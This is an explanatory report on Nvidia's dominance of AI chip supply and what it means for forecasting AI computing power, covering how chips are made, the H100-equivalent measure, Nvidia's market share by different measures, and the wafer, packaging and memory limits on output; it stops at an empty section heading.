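# Nvidia's dominance of AI chip supply and what it means for forecasts of computing power

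## How AI chips are made, sold and counted

An AI chip is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic used to train and run artificial intelligence models. Large data centres hold hundreds of thousands of these chips. The leading seller is Nvidia, a Californian company that started out in graphics for video games, which is why people still call its AI chips graphics processing units, or GPUs. By the end of 2025, Nvidia's chips accounted for over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use worldwide, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps public databases of AI hardware. A forecast of the world's AI computing power, or "compute", is therefore largely a forecast of how much Nvidia will ship.

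Researchers forecast compute because it is one of the main inputs to AI progress. Developers need it for large training runs and, as Epoch AI points out, for the experiments that lead to further advances. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites an estimate that larger numbers of chips explain about 40% of the growth in training compute, longer training runs about 33% and faster chips about 27%. Governments also have reason to forecast compute, since several of them restrict chip exports or attach legal duties to models trained above a set amount of compute. Nvidia has to forecast demand because it orders parts long before it knows what customers will buy.

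### From a design to a data centre

Nvidia's role is to design the chips. Its engineers set the requirements for a chip, write an abstract model of the circuit's logic, and use specialised software to turn that model into a physical layout. Designing a cutting-edge AI chip takes a year or longer, according to IAPS. From early on, the engineers design for one particular manufacturing process, using a kit of rules and data that the factory supplies. To move the chip to another company's process, they would have to redo much of the physical design.

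Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) describes the company's strategy as "fabless", meaning that it relies on outside suppliers for every phase of manufacturing. Its most important supplier is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a foundry, or company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. Nvidia also lists Samsung as a foundry, but Epoch AI records that the Hopper and Blackwell generations, which include nearly all the AI chips Nvidia has sold since 2023, use TSMC's 4N and 4NP processes. Both processes belong to the 5 nm family, one of the two newest in wide use for AI chips.

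TSMC starts with a wafer, a 12-inch disc of very pure silicon. It coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, projects a pattern onto it with ultraviolet light, and etches the pattern into the material underneath. It then repeats this with new patterns and materials to build up layers, over hundreds of steps. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. The finished wafer carries a grid of identical logic dies, the pieces of silicon that will do the arithmetic.

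A logic die is of little use for AI without fast memory beside it. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory, called high-bandwidth memory or HBM, by stacking memory dies and wiring them together vertically through the silicon. HBM is the most expensive component of an AI chip. Nvidia buys the stacks, which must be available before the next stage can begin.

That stage is packaging, for which TSMC uses a process called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). TSMC places the working logic dies next to the HBM stacks on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon whose dense wiring carries data between them. The assembly then goes on a substrate that connects it to a circuit board. Nvidia's H100, the main chip of the Hopper generation, has one logic die in its package, while a Blackwell chip has two.

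Epoch AI estimates that TSMC fabricates the logic dies roughly 16 weeks before a finished chip ships and packages them roughly 8 weeks before. The dies in a chip that ships in mid-April were therefore started before the new year. These are modelling assumptions, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* uses 12 weeks for the logic dies. The difference hardly affects an annual total but can move production from one quarter to the next. Because production takes months, many chips are half built at any moment. At the end of September 2025, for example, some Blackwell chips had used logic wafers but not yet any packaging capacity or memory.

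Nvidia reports that it has sometimes faced lead times of more than 12 months, and that it has paid deposits and premiums and placed non-cancellable orders to secure supply. Some of next year's output is therefore already under contract, but contracts for parts don't guarantee finished chips, because a shortage of any one component can delay the rest.

After the chips are packaged and tested, contract manufacturers build them into servers. Nvidia names Hon Hai (Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet as manufacturers it uses for this. The usual Blackwell product is a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 general-purpose processors, networked so that the whole rack can work on a single model. According to *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, by the Epoch researchers You, Somala and Edelman (2025), most servers seem to reach buyers through other firms, such as Dell and Supermicro, rather than fully assembled from Nvidia.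 The buyers include cloud companies, which use the servers themselves or rent them out.

The launch of Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, shows how far apart the milestones on this path can be. Tu (2026) reported in *Foxconn says Nvidia's Vera Rubin AI products remain on track for 2026* that Foxconn expected in June 2026 to ship the new systems before the end of September. Nvidia (2026) described Vera Rubin as "now in full production" in its results for the quarter that ended in July, but Epoch AI found that the company had recognised no revenue from Rubin in that quarter. These statements can all be true, but a forecaster who took "full production" to mean chips at work in data centres would have been months early.

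### Nvidia designs, TSMC manufactures

Because Nvidia designs its chips and TSMC makes them, supply is concentrated at two separate points, which a forecast has to treat differently. Google, Amazon and AMD also design AI chips and have TSMC make them. If Google's chips took business from Nvidia, design would become less concentrated, but the world would depend on TSMC as much as before. Nvidia could also move some production to another foundry without losing any customers, which would make only manufacturing less concentrated. Huawei is the main exception to the reliance on TSMC, because US export controls restricted its access to the company and pushed it into a separate supply chain.

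Nvidia's position mostly affects what buyers pay for compute, when a new generation of chips arrives, and how much outsiders can learn from one company's accounts, while TSMC's affects how many chips all the designers together can have. A forecaster who confuses the two is likely either to add a rival's planned chips to Nvidia's as if wafers were unlimited, or to treat a setback for Nvidia as a loss of manufacturing capacity when other designers could take over that capacity.

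Nvidia designs chips and relies on other companies to manufacture them, but it has begun to help pay for its suppliers' expansion and reserve some of the output. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) describes deals with six suppliers of substrates, packaging, testing and optical parts. The reserved output should arrive from 2027 through 2028. The suppliers still own and run the plants.

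### The H100-equivalent

A plain count of chips says little, because a new chip can do many times the work of an old one. It can also mislead. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has presented sales figures that treat each of the two dies in a Blackwell package as a GPU, which doubles the number of units without adding any hardware. Epoch AI therefore converts chips into H100-equivalents, or H100e. One H100e is the rated peak speed of a single Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The calculation in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, its database of shipments, is:

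H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit speed of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit speed of an H100)

Speed here means arithmetic operations per second, and "8-bit" means that each number is stored in eight binary digits. *Chip Specifications*, by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Nvidia's B300, the later version of Blackwell, is rated at nearly 5,000 trillion, so one B300 counts as about 2.5 H100e. You et al. use the rating for a B300 inside a rack system, which is 10% higher than the rating for the same chip on its own. The standalone rating would give about 2.3 H100e.

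Epoch AI chose the 8-bit format because it is now common both for running models and for training them at the major labs. The ratios between chips would usually be about the same with 16-bit numbers, since halving the number of bits tends to double the speed. But Blackwell chips also have circuits for the 4-bit format, while SemiAnalysis lists no 4-bit speed for the H100, so a developer who runs a model in 4-bit numbers gains speed from a B300 that the factor of 2.5 does not include.

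Memory is a larger omission. The H200, which followed the H100, has 141 gigabytes of memory against 80, but it counts as one H100e because its arithmetic is no faster. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, judges it the better chip for inference, which means running a finished model. The H100's specifications show why. It can read 3.35 trillion bytes a second from memory, so it must perform about 590 operations on each byte to reach its rated speed. A model generating text does about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, per weight (a number learned in training) for each piece of text. If each weight is 8 bits, or one byte, the chip would have to work on nearly 300 pieces at once to keep its arithmetic units busy. With fewer, those units are idle much of the time while data loads, and faster memory helps more than faster arithmetic.

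H100e also excludes networking and software. On one reasoning workload, Nvidia reports a 15-fold gain for its 72-GPU Blackwell rack over the H200, far more than the difference in rated speed per chip. This is a vendor's figure for a favourable case, but part of the gain comes from faster links between chips, which H100e doesn't measure. Nvidia also reports that new software cut the cost of generating text with one model fivefold in two months, on the same chips and so with no change in H100e.

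A chip's rating also doesn't measure utilisation, which is how much of the chip's capacity is used in practice. Real programs run below peak speed, and some chips sit idle for part of the day. Utilisation varies with the operator and the task.

In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index, which takes account of memory and communication between chips as well as speed, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Applied to sales data, the index showed growth of 4.6 times in one year for agentic inference, in which models work through long tasks in many steps. Rated 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times over the same period, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. H100e therefore understated that year's growth for agentic inference by a factor of almost 1.8. It is a better guide to training, where chips process large batches of data and arithmetic is more often the limit. It is also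 practical, because forecasters can calculate it for almost any chip from a published specification.

### Stock, flow and chips that are switched on

The compute stock is all the AI computing power delivered so far, and the compute flow is the amount delivered in a given period, such as a quarter. Epoch AI finds that the flow has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months.

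Growth that fast means most of the stock is recent. If the compute delivered each year keeps growing by a factor of 2.5, the total stock eventually grows at the same rate. The stock a year ago was then 1 ÷ 2.5, or 40%, of what it is today, so 60% of all the compute ever delivered came in the last twelve months, and 84% came in the last two years. This is why Epoch AI can begin its Nvidia data in 2022 and make no deduction for retired chips. How long AI chips last is disputed, but old chips contribute so little to the total that an error in the latest few quarters of Nvidia's sales matters much more.

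The same arithmetic shows why forecasters must specify whether they are predicting the flow of new compute or the total stock. If the next twelve months added only as much compute as the last twelve, the stock would still rise from 100 to 160, compared with 250 if the flow kept growing. A bad year for chip production shows up immediately in the flow but only slows the growth of the stock.

Both quantities usually refer to chips delivered, which may not be running yet. Epoch AI aims to count chips that are ready for installation, whether or not a data centre has brought them online. Installation requires a building, cooling and a great deal of electricity, because a data centre typically draws about twice the rated power of the chips inside it. When that power is late, chips stay in warehouses. Nvidia warns investors that shortages of energy or data-centre space could delay its customers'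 projects, and that expanding the energy supply takes years.

Comparing the number of chips sold with the number found in data centres could in principle show how many are waiting to be used. Epoch AI counts chips in data centres, partly from satellite images and permits. In September 2026 its *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. That coverage is too low to measure idle hardware, because most of the chips missing from the count must be in data centres that the researchers have not yet catalogued.

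Counts of AI chips also need to separate ownership from use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes estimates of the compute that AI developers use, rather than own. For example, the AI company Anthropic is by far the largest user of the Trainium chips that Amazon designs and installs in its own data centres. Adding Anthropic's compute to Amazon's would count many chips twice.

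## How large Nvidia's share is, by each measure

Published figures for Nvidia's share of AI chips range from under 40% to over 90%. On the same day in November 2026, *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill* (Koh, 2026) cited industry estimates of around 80% of high-end data-centre chips, and *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (Hindustan Times, 2026) gave about three-fifths of AI computing power. The two figures are compatible because they measure different things. Some analysts count chips, while others count the compute those chips provide or the money buyers spend on them. Some include only chips on general sale, which leaves out those Google and Amazon design for themselves. Other figures measure Nvidia's share of TSMC's packaging capacity, which indicates who will receive future chips rather than who supplied the existing ones.

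### Three shares from one quarter

Epoch AI's sales database is detailed enough to calculate several of these shares for the same set of chips. The totals below are sums of its estimates for July to September 2025, as they stood in January 2026. Google's chips are its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs).

| Designer | Chips | H100e | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1,032,000 | 2,373,000 | $39.5 billion |
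| Google | 781,000 | 796,000 | $3.6 billion |
| Amazon | 575,000 | 388,000 | $2.3 billion |
| Huawei | 200,000 | 132,000 | $3.7 billion |
| AMD | 114,000 | 203,000 | $2.1 billion |
| All five | 2,702,000 | 3,892,000 | $51.2 billion |

Nvidia's total consists of about 541,000 B300s, 347,000 B200s, 127,000 H100s and H200s, and 17,000 H20s, a much weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China. Each B200 or B300 counts as roughly 2.5 H100e, each H100 or H200 as one, and each H20 as 0.15, which gives 2.37 million H100e. Nvidia accounted for 38% of the chips (1.03 million of 2.70 million), 61% of the compute (2.37 million H100e of 3.89 million) and 77% of the spending ($39.5 billion of $51.2 billion).

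The share rises from one measure to the next because Nvidia's chips are both more powerful and more expensive than most others. Its average chip that quarter provided 2.3 H100e and cost about $38,000, while the average chip from the other four designers provided 0.9 H100e and cost about $7,000. If every designer had charged the same per H100e, Nvidia's share of spending would also have been 61%, so the other 16 percentage points come from its higher prices.

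The figures in Amazon's row are too high. Epoch AI had estimated that Amazon received 2.5 million Trainium2 chips over 2024 and 2025, but in February 2026 Amazon disclosed a total of 1.4 million. Epoch AI now estimates that Amazon received about 650,000 in the second half of 2025, or about 325,000 a quarter instead of 575,000. With that correction, Nvidia's share is 42% of chips, 64% of compute and 79% of spending.

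Even the Nvidia estimates, which Epoch AI trusts most, are uncertain. If the true numbers for all four groups of Nvidia chips were at the bottom of Epoch AI's 90% ranges, and the other designers' numbers matched the table, Nvidia's share of compute would be 57%. At the top of the ranges, it would be 65%.

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all rely on TSMC, a dependence that none of these shares measures. Together they account for 97% of the quarter's H100e. Huawei accounts for the other 3%, and it also used TSMC's logic dies before the export controls tightened.

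### What each measure is good for

Share of chips is the least informative measure of computing power. In the first quarter of 2025, H20s made up 30% of the AI chips that Nvidia sold but only 3% of the compute. Counting Blackwell dies instead of packages, as Huang has done, would raise Nvidia's share in the third quarter from 38% to 53% if other companies' chips were still counted by package. Meta has deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own MTIA chips, but Epoch AI believes that most are older models with a small fraction of an H100's computing power. Adding them to the count would reduce Nvidia's share of chips but have little effect on its share of compute. Chip counts are still useful for checking estimates, because companies sometimes disclose them, as Amazon did.

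Nvidia's share of H100e is the right measure for forecasting compute. More is known about Nvidia's output than about any other company's, and dividing that output by this share gives an estimate for the world. In the table, 2.37 million H100e divided by 0.61 gives 3.89 million. Dividing by Nvidia's share of chips or spending would give the wrong total.

Nvidia's share of spending shows how much of the industry's budget depends on its prices. Koh's figure of around 80% is closest to this measure. Epoch AI's estimates for January 2023 to September 2025 also come to 80%, with $219 billion of the $275 billion total going to Nvidia. The 2023 data cover only Nvidia and Google, so the true share was probably a little lower.

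Epoch AI's spending figures don't use the same kind of price for every designer, though. For Nvidia and AMD, Epoch AI uses the price that customers pay. For TPUs, it uses what Google pays Broadcom, the company that turns Google's designs into finished chips. That was a fair comparison while Google was the only direct customer, but Broadcom planned to begin selling TPUs to outside companies such as Anthropic in 2026. Epoch AI intends to switch to the average price that all TPU customers pay. If the outside customers pay more than Google does, the switch will lower Nvidia's share of spending even if Nvidia sells just as many chips.

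Calculating Nvidia's share from its reported data-centre revenue can also overstate it. *Is Nvidia's Valuation Justified as New Competitors Close the AI Gap?*, a financial news digest from AllMind AI, puts that revenue at $51.2 billion for the third fiscal quarter, which ended in late October 2025. Epoch AI's total for all five designers from July to September happens to be the same, so dividing one by the other would give Nvidia a 100% share. But Nvidia's figure includes networking equipment, typically 15% to 20% of the total, and its fiscal quarter ends almost a month later.

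### The market in which Nvidia has 90%

AllMind AI also puts Nvidia's share at "roughly 90%", but does not name the analyst who made the estimate. The figure covers only data-centre GPUs, so it excludes Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, which do the same work. The data-centre GPU market is close to the "merchant" market, meaning chips that a designer sells to other companies. Outside China, AMD is the only other large seller.

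Epoch AI's numbers support the estimate for that market. Nvidia and AMD sold 1.15 million chips in the third quarter of 2025, and Nvidia accounted for 90% of the chips, 92% of the computing power (measured in H100 equivalents) and 95% of the spending. Huawei also sells AI chips to other companies, almost all of them in China. Including Huawei would reduce Nvidia's share to 77% of the chips and 88% of the computing power.

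The 90% figure is relevant to a company that wants to buy AI chips and has no design of its own, because it shows how few alternatives there are. A competition authority might look at the same market. The figure is a poor guide to world supply because it leaves out the second-largest designer. A forecaster who assumed Nvidia's 2.37 million H100e were 90% of world output would estimate a total of 2.64 million and miss about a third of the compute delivered that quarter.

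Nvidia also leads by measures unrelated to sales. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts how often AI research papers cite each kind of chip, and projects 49,339 citations for the year. The index tracks what researchers report using, so TPUs in a data centre don't count unless a paper mentions them.

### The trend since 2022

Nvidia's share of the compute stock appears to have fallen steeply. Adding up Epoch AI's quarterly estimates gives a share of 100% in September 2022, 87% at the end of 2023 and 68% at the end of 2024. For the last quarter of 2025, Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives sales of 2.96 million H100e for Nvidia and 976,000 for Google. Including those sales gives Nvidia 65% of the stock at the end of 2025 and Google 18%. The correction to Amazon's numbers raises Nvidia's share to just over 66%.

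Part of this decline is an artefact of the data, which begin in 2022 for Nvidia, in late 2022 for Google and in 2024 for AMD, Amazon and Huawei. Nvidia had 100% in September 2022 because the data included no other designer. When AMD, Amazon and Huawei were added, Nvidia's share of quarterly sales dropped from 84% at the end of 2023 to 62% in the first quarter of 2024. If Google is the only rival counted in both quarters, the share drops only to 82%.

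Epoch AI does not fill in the missing years, and believes the three designers sold less before 2024. In the first quarter of 2024 they accounted for 25% of the compute sold. If their share had been the same in 2022 and 2023, Nvidia's share of the stock at the end of 2023 would have been 65%, not 87%. The true figure is probably between the two, so the data aren't enough to determine how far Nvidia's share of the stock has fallen.

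The quarterly shares since the start of 2024 are a better guide, since they cover all five designers. Nvidia's share of the compute sold stayed between 61% and 65% in every quarter up to September 2025, and Voronoi puts it at 65.5% for the final quarter. Google's share rose from 13% to 22% over the two years. Most of that gain came from AMD, Amazon and Huawei, whose combined share fell from 25% to 13%, although the correction to Amazon's numbers explains some of the fall. Google also grew faster than Nvidia, which sold 4.7 times as much compute as Google in early 2024 and 3.0 times as much by the end of 2025.

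All these percentages leave out smaller designers, such as Microsoft, Intel and the start-up Cerebras. Epoch AI thinks the chips it doesn't track make up less than 10% of the world's stock. If they made up the full 10%, Nvidia's 66% would shrink to about 60%, which is the three-fifths that Hindustan Times reported. Most additions would change Nvidia's share far less. Epoch AI has since added Cambricon, a Chinese designer that sold about 110,000 AI chips in 2025, equivalent to some 29,000 H100e, or 0.3% of the more than 10 million H100e sold that year.

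### Figures for 2026

Some of the most striking figures for 2026 describe narrower markets. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports an estimate by the market research firm IDC of shares of the data-centre AI chip market in China in the first half of the year. The 34% is Nvidia's share of chips shipped, not of computing power. According to AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), Nvidia shipped 678,000 of the 2.008 million chips IDC counted, 44% fewer than a year earlier.

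IDC also seems to count chips that Epoch AI leaves out. If Nvidia's shipments to China fell 44% to 678,000, they were about 1.2 million in the first half of 2025. Epoch AI estimates only about 515,000 H20s, the main AI chip that Nvidia could legally sell there at the time. The difference is probably mostly cheaper models, which would make IDC's share even less comparable with the ones above.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) found in April that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia over the previous year as China's leading source of AI computing power, at least by rated speed. One reason is that a Huawei 910C counts as about 0.77 H100e, five times as much as Nvidia's H20. Which company leads in China doesn't matter much for the world total, because Chinese companies own only about 5% of global AI compute.

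Michael Cembalest, chairman of market and investment strategy at J.P. Morgan Asset Management, found that Nvidia's GPUs make up only 39% of the computing infrastructure that developers of the most advanced models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, have contracted to buy (reported in Eastmoney, *摩根大通分析师：英伟达AI算力合约份额从83%降至39%*, 2026). For comparison, he put Nvidia's share of all AI chip revenue from 2023 to 2025 at 83%.

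That comparison exaggerates the decline, because it switches from revenue to computing infrastructure. In the third quarter of 2025, measuring compute instead of spending would have lowered Nvidia's share by 16 points without any change in what people bought. The comparison also switches from all buyers to a small group that includes Anthropic, a heavy user of Amazon's and Google's chips. Epoch AI's best guess, in *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100e at the end of 2025, out of perhaps 16 million in operation worldwide. Even so, 39% is well below Nvidia's 61% to 65% of recent compute sales. If other buyers make similar choices, Nvidia's share will fall as these contracts turn into deliveries.

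### Who designs the chips and who owns them

Nvidia designed about two-thirds of the world's AI compute but owns very little of it. Even its own cloud service runs mostly on capacity rented from Oracle and smaller cloud companies. The owners are mainly the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of global AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Ownership became more concentrated while Nvidia's share of sales hardly changed.

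Google ranks second as a chip designer, with 18% of the stock, but it is the largest owner because it has kept its TPUs and also bought Nvidia's chips. It owns about 5 million H100e, or roughly a quarter of the world total. Almost 4 million of that comes from TPUs (range 3.1 to 4.5 million), and most of the rest comes from Nvidia. The other four hyperscalers have acquired most of their compute from Nvidia.

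The rankings of chip designers and chip owners will become less closely linked. Epoch AI (2026) counts Google as the owner of every TPU and Amazon as the owner of every Trainium chip, but plans to revisit this as Broadcom sells TPUs to other companies. A TPU that Anthropic buys adds to Google's share as a designer and to Anthropic's as an owner. Renting a chip changes neither the designer's share nor the owner's.

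Smuggling, by contrast, affects only the figures for who owns the chips. Epoch AI's estimate for Chinese companies excludes chips that reached China in breach of US export controls. Epoch AI cites research by Grunewald and Fist that put the number of smuggled Nvidia chips at over 100,000 in 2024. Nvidia's total still includes these chips because it had already sold them. The estimate for Chinese companies also excludes compute they rent in other countries, which belongs to the owners of the data centres there.

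## What limits the number of AI chips

Nvidia's share of sales describes how designers divide the supply of AI chips. The size of that supply depends on three manufacturing inputs: leading-edge wafers, CoWoS packaging and HBM. Every chip needs all three, and a surplus of one can't make up for a shortage of another, so the scarcest input sets the output:

chips per month = the smallest of (chips the logic wafers allow, chips the CoWoS capacity allows, chips the HBM allows)

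Because Nvidia and its main rivals rely on the same suppliers, a shortage of any input limits them all. Extra capacity for one input may not increase chip output. For example, a 50% increase in packaging capacity adds no chips if high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is already the scarcest input.

### Leading-edge wafers

TSMC makes about 90% of the world's leading-edge wafers, and its only competitors are Samsung and Intel. It doesn't publish wafer counts, so Epoch AI estimates them by dividing TSMC's reported revenue from each node by an estimated price per wafer. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from its N3 node. At an estimated $20,000 a wafer, that is about 400,000 wafers, or 133,000 a month. The same method gives 192,000 a month for the N5 family. SemiAnalysis put N3 shipments for that quarter at 385,000 wafers.

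TSMC's N3 output grew by 64% between the first and last quarters of 2025, and its N5 output by 30%. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) cites expectations of 140,000 to 200,000 N3 wafers a month by the end of 2026. Some of that growth comes from converting N5 lines to N3, which is possible because the two families share 85% to 90% of their tools. A forecaster who adds the new N3 capacity without subtracting the converted N5 lines counts the same machines twice.

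TSMC's total capacity grows far more slowly. On its October 2026 earnings call, the company said this capacity had historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*. It plans to put most of its future expansion into advanced nodes.

The main obstacle to faster growth is cleanroom space, the dust-free halls that TSMC has to build before it can install equipment. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), a SemiAnalysis report from March, forecast that TSMC would fall short of demand for the next two years. It also notes that TSMC's capital spending passed its previous peak only in 2025, although the AI boom began in late 2022. TSMC plans to spend a record $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, but most of the resulting wafers will come later. *台积电法说会* (张) reported from the October earnings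 call that TSMC would add another N3 factory in Tainan, with mass production planned for the first half of 2028. TSMC is installing equipment in its completed second factory building in Arizona, where production should start in the third quarter of 2027, earlier than planned.

Until then, TSMC can only get more out of its existing capacity. Chiam and colleagues expected effective N3 utilisation to exceed 100% in the second half of 2026, as TSMC moved some process steps to other factories. Phone makers are also moving from N3 to the newer 2 nm node, N2, which frees N3 capacity. TSMC expects annual N2 output to double in 2027, according to *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026).

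### CoWoS packaging

The industry also counts packaging capacity in wafers, but these are separate from the logic wafers. A CoWoS wafer carries a grid of interposers, each of which becomes the base of one chip, so every AI chip uses part of a logic wafer and part of a CoWoS wafer. Hopper chips sit on a single large piece of silicon, a version called CoWoS-S. Blackwell uses CoWoS-L, which connects the dies through small silicon bridges. The teardown in TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025) found eight HBM stacks in a B200. Each of the B200's two logic dies is close to the largest size a lithography machine can print at once.

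TSMC doesn't disclose its CoWoS capacity. Epoch AI's figures for 2023 to 2025 come from industry analysts, and the later ones are forecasts or reports from suppliers.

| Year-end | CoWoS wafers a month | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | Epoch AI |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | Epoch AI |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | Epoch AI |
| 2026 | 88,000 | DIGITIMES, mid-2025 forecast |
| 2026 | 90,000–110,000 | Epoch AI |
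| 2026 | 130,000 | Supplier reports, July 2026 |
| 2027 | 160,000–170,000 | Morgan Stanley |
| 2027 | 200,000 or more | Supplier reports, July 2026 |

The forecasts for 2026 have risen. In its mid-2025 forecast, DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology news and research company, also thought a shortage in 2026 fairly unlikely. A year later, AI Gossip (2026) relayed a supply-chain report that TSMC would reach 130,000, up from an original target of 110,000. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) gives the same figure and forecasts that TSMC will double it to 260,000 by 2028.

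Morgan Stanley forecasts 160,000 to 170,000 wafers for 2027, according to Longport's *Morgan Stanley*. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) describes the figure of at least 200,000 as market chatter. Some in the market hope for 240,000 to 260,000 by the end of that year. The higher figures come from unnamed suppliers, some of whom sell equipment to TSMC and may tend to be optimistic. But the cautious forecasts for 2026 turned out too low, so 200,000 is plausible.

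All these numbers are monthly capacity at the end of a year. If capacity rose steadily from 70,000 to 130,000 wafers a month during 2026, the average was 100,000 a month and the year's output was 1.2 million wafers. Multiplying the year-end figure by twelve would give 1.56 million, which is 30% too many. Epoch AI's estimates imply about 644,000 wafers for 2025.

Packaging capacity can grow faster than wafer capacity. It increased almost fivefold in the two years to the end of 2025. Chen reported that equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive after an order, much less time than it takes to build and equip a wafer factory. Packaging companies such as ASE and Amkor can also do work similar to TSMC's, and Intel offers a competing technology called EMIB, which Google and Amazon have begun to adopt. The world therefore depends less on TSMC for packaging than for leading-edge wafers.

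However, the number of chips grows more slowly than the number of CoWoS wafers because packages are getting larger. TSMC now mass-produces packages with five times the area that a lithography machine can print at once, and is developing versions with nine and fourteen times that area. Larger packages contain more computing hardware, but fewer fit on a wafer.

### High-bandwidth memory

HBM starts as DRAM, the ordinary working memory in phones and computers. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron etch channels through the DRAM dies, fill them with copper, grind the dies thin and bond eight or twelve of them into a stack. Each stage needs its own equipment. IFP notes that SK Hynix, the largest producer, depends almost entirely on one company, Hanmi, for its bonding machines, and that these machines limit its output at least as much as the supply of DRAM wafers does.

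Chiam and colleagues estimate that HBM also takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM, and that the ratio is approaching four with the new HBM4 generation. Meanwhile, the memory in each AI chip has grown from 80 gigabytes in an H100 to 288 in a B300.

Epoch AI measures HBM supply in dollars because producers don't publish volumes. Micron put the world market at about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates $11.2 billion for the last quarter of 2025. Dollar figures reflect changes in price as well as volume, so they measure supply less precisely than a wafer count would.

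Memory production is also expanding slowly. Samsung planned to raise its HBM capacity by nearly 50%, to about 250,000 wafers a month, by the end of 2026. But Samsung has only about a fifth of the market, so IFP calculates that its expansion adds about 10% to world supply. SK Hynix and Micron are building new factories that won't reach mass production until 2027 at the earliest. By August 2026, producers had already sold all of their 2027 DRAM and HBM output, according to iClarified's *Global DRAM Production Sold Out Through 2027 as AI Demand Tightens Supply* (2026). Samsung has warned that the shortage could last until 2028 (Amir, 2026, *Samsung warns RAM-pocalypse could last until 2028*).

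Memory makers could in principle convert ordinary DRAM lines to make HBM. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25% fall in shipments of consumer devices would free DRAM equal to nearly 80% of 2026 HBM demand, measured in bits. HBM needs three to four times as much wafer capacity per bit, so the converted lines would meet only 20% to 27% of that demand, and only if the companies had enough stacking equipment. The companies also have less reason to convert than they used to, because ordinary DRAM prices have risen so far that its profit margins match or exceed those on HBM under existing contracts.

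### Epoch AI's estimate for 2025

Epoch AI's component study compares these supplies with what Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used. It derives wafer counts from TSMC's revenue and, for CoWoS, interpolates linearly between the analysts' year-end figures. For HBM, it divides a producer's revenue by its market share and checks the result against the annual totals.

On the demand side, the researchers start from the number of chips each designer sold and shift it back to the quarter in which factories used the inputs. They then add chips that used up inputs without reaching a customer. In 2025 these included 600,000 to 700,000 H20s that Nvidia could no longer sell to China and about 700,000 H200s in its inventory. Three formulas convert chips into inputs:

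logic wafers = chips ÷ (chips' worth of dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

CoWoS wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

HBM = chips × memory per chip ÷ packaging yield

Yield is the fraction of dies or packages that work. Packaging yield appears in all three formulas because a failed package ruins the dies and memory inside it.

Most of the numbers in these formulas are estimates, so Epoch AI runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation 10,000 times. Each time, it picks a value for every uncertain quantity, such as the price of a wafer or the yield, from a plausible range. Epoch AI publishes the median result and the range that contains 90% of the results.

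Epoch AI first found that the four designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its 3–5 nm wafers. Its fuller study gives about 87% of CoWoS, 90% of HBM and 10% of wafers. The designers' estimated use barely changed. For logic, it was about 400,000 wafers in both versions (12% of 3.2 to 3.5 million in the first and 10% of 3.8 million in the second). The wafer share was higher in the first version because Epoch AI assumed a longer delay between wafer and finished chip, so it compared the same chips with an earlier period, when TSMC was making fewer wafers.

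Other analysts' figures are mostly close to Epoch AI's. TrendForce estimates that Nvidia bought 68% of HBM by value in 2025, compared with Epoch AI's 69%. The widest gap is for Google. JP Morgan estimates 96,000 CoWoS wafers, 19% more than Epoch AI's 81,000, perhaps because the bank includes other chips that Broadcom makes.

The share of an input that goes to AI chips indicates how easily AI designers could get more of it, but doesn't show whether it is scarce. Manufacturers make HBM almost entirely for AI, so AI chips would take most of it even in a glut. Stronger evidence of scarcity is that suppliers had sold out. AI chips used only 12% of wafers, but phones and computers kept TSMC's wafer lines busy. To increase their wafer supply by half, AI designers needed to outbid other customers for another 6% of the total. Packaging and HBM had too few other customers to outbid, so making more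 AI chips required new capacity.

### How the limit has moved

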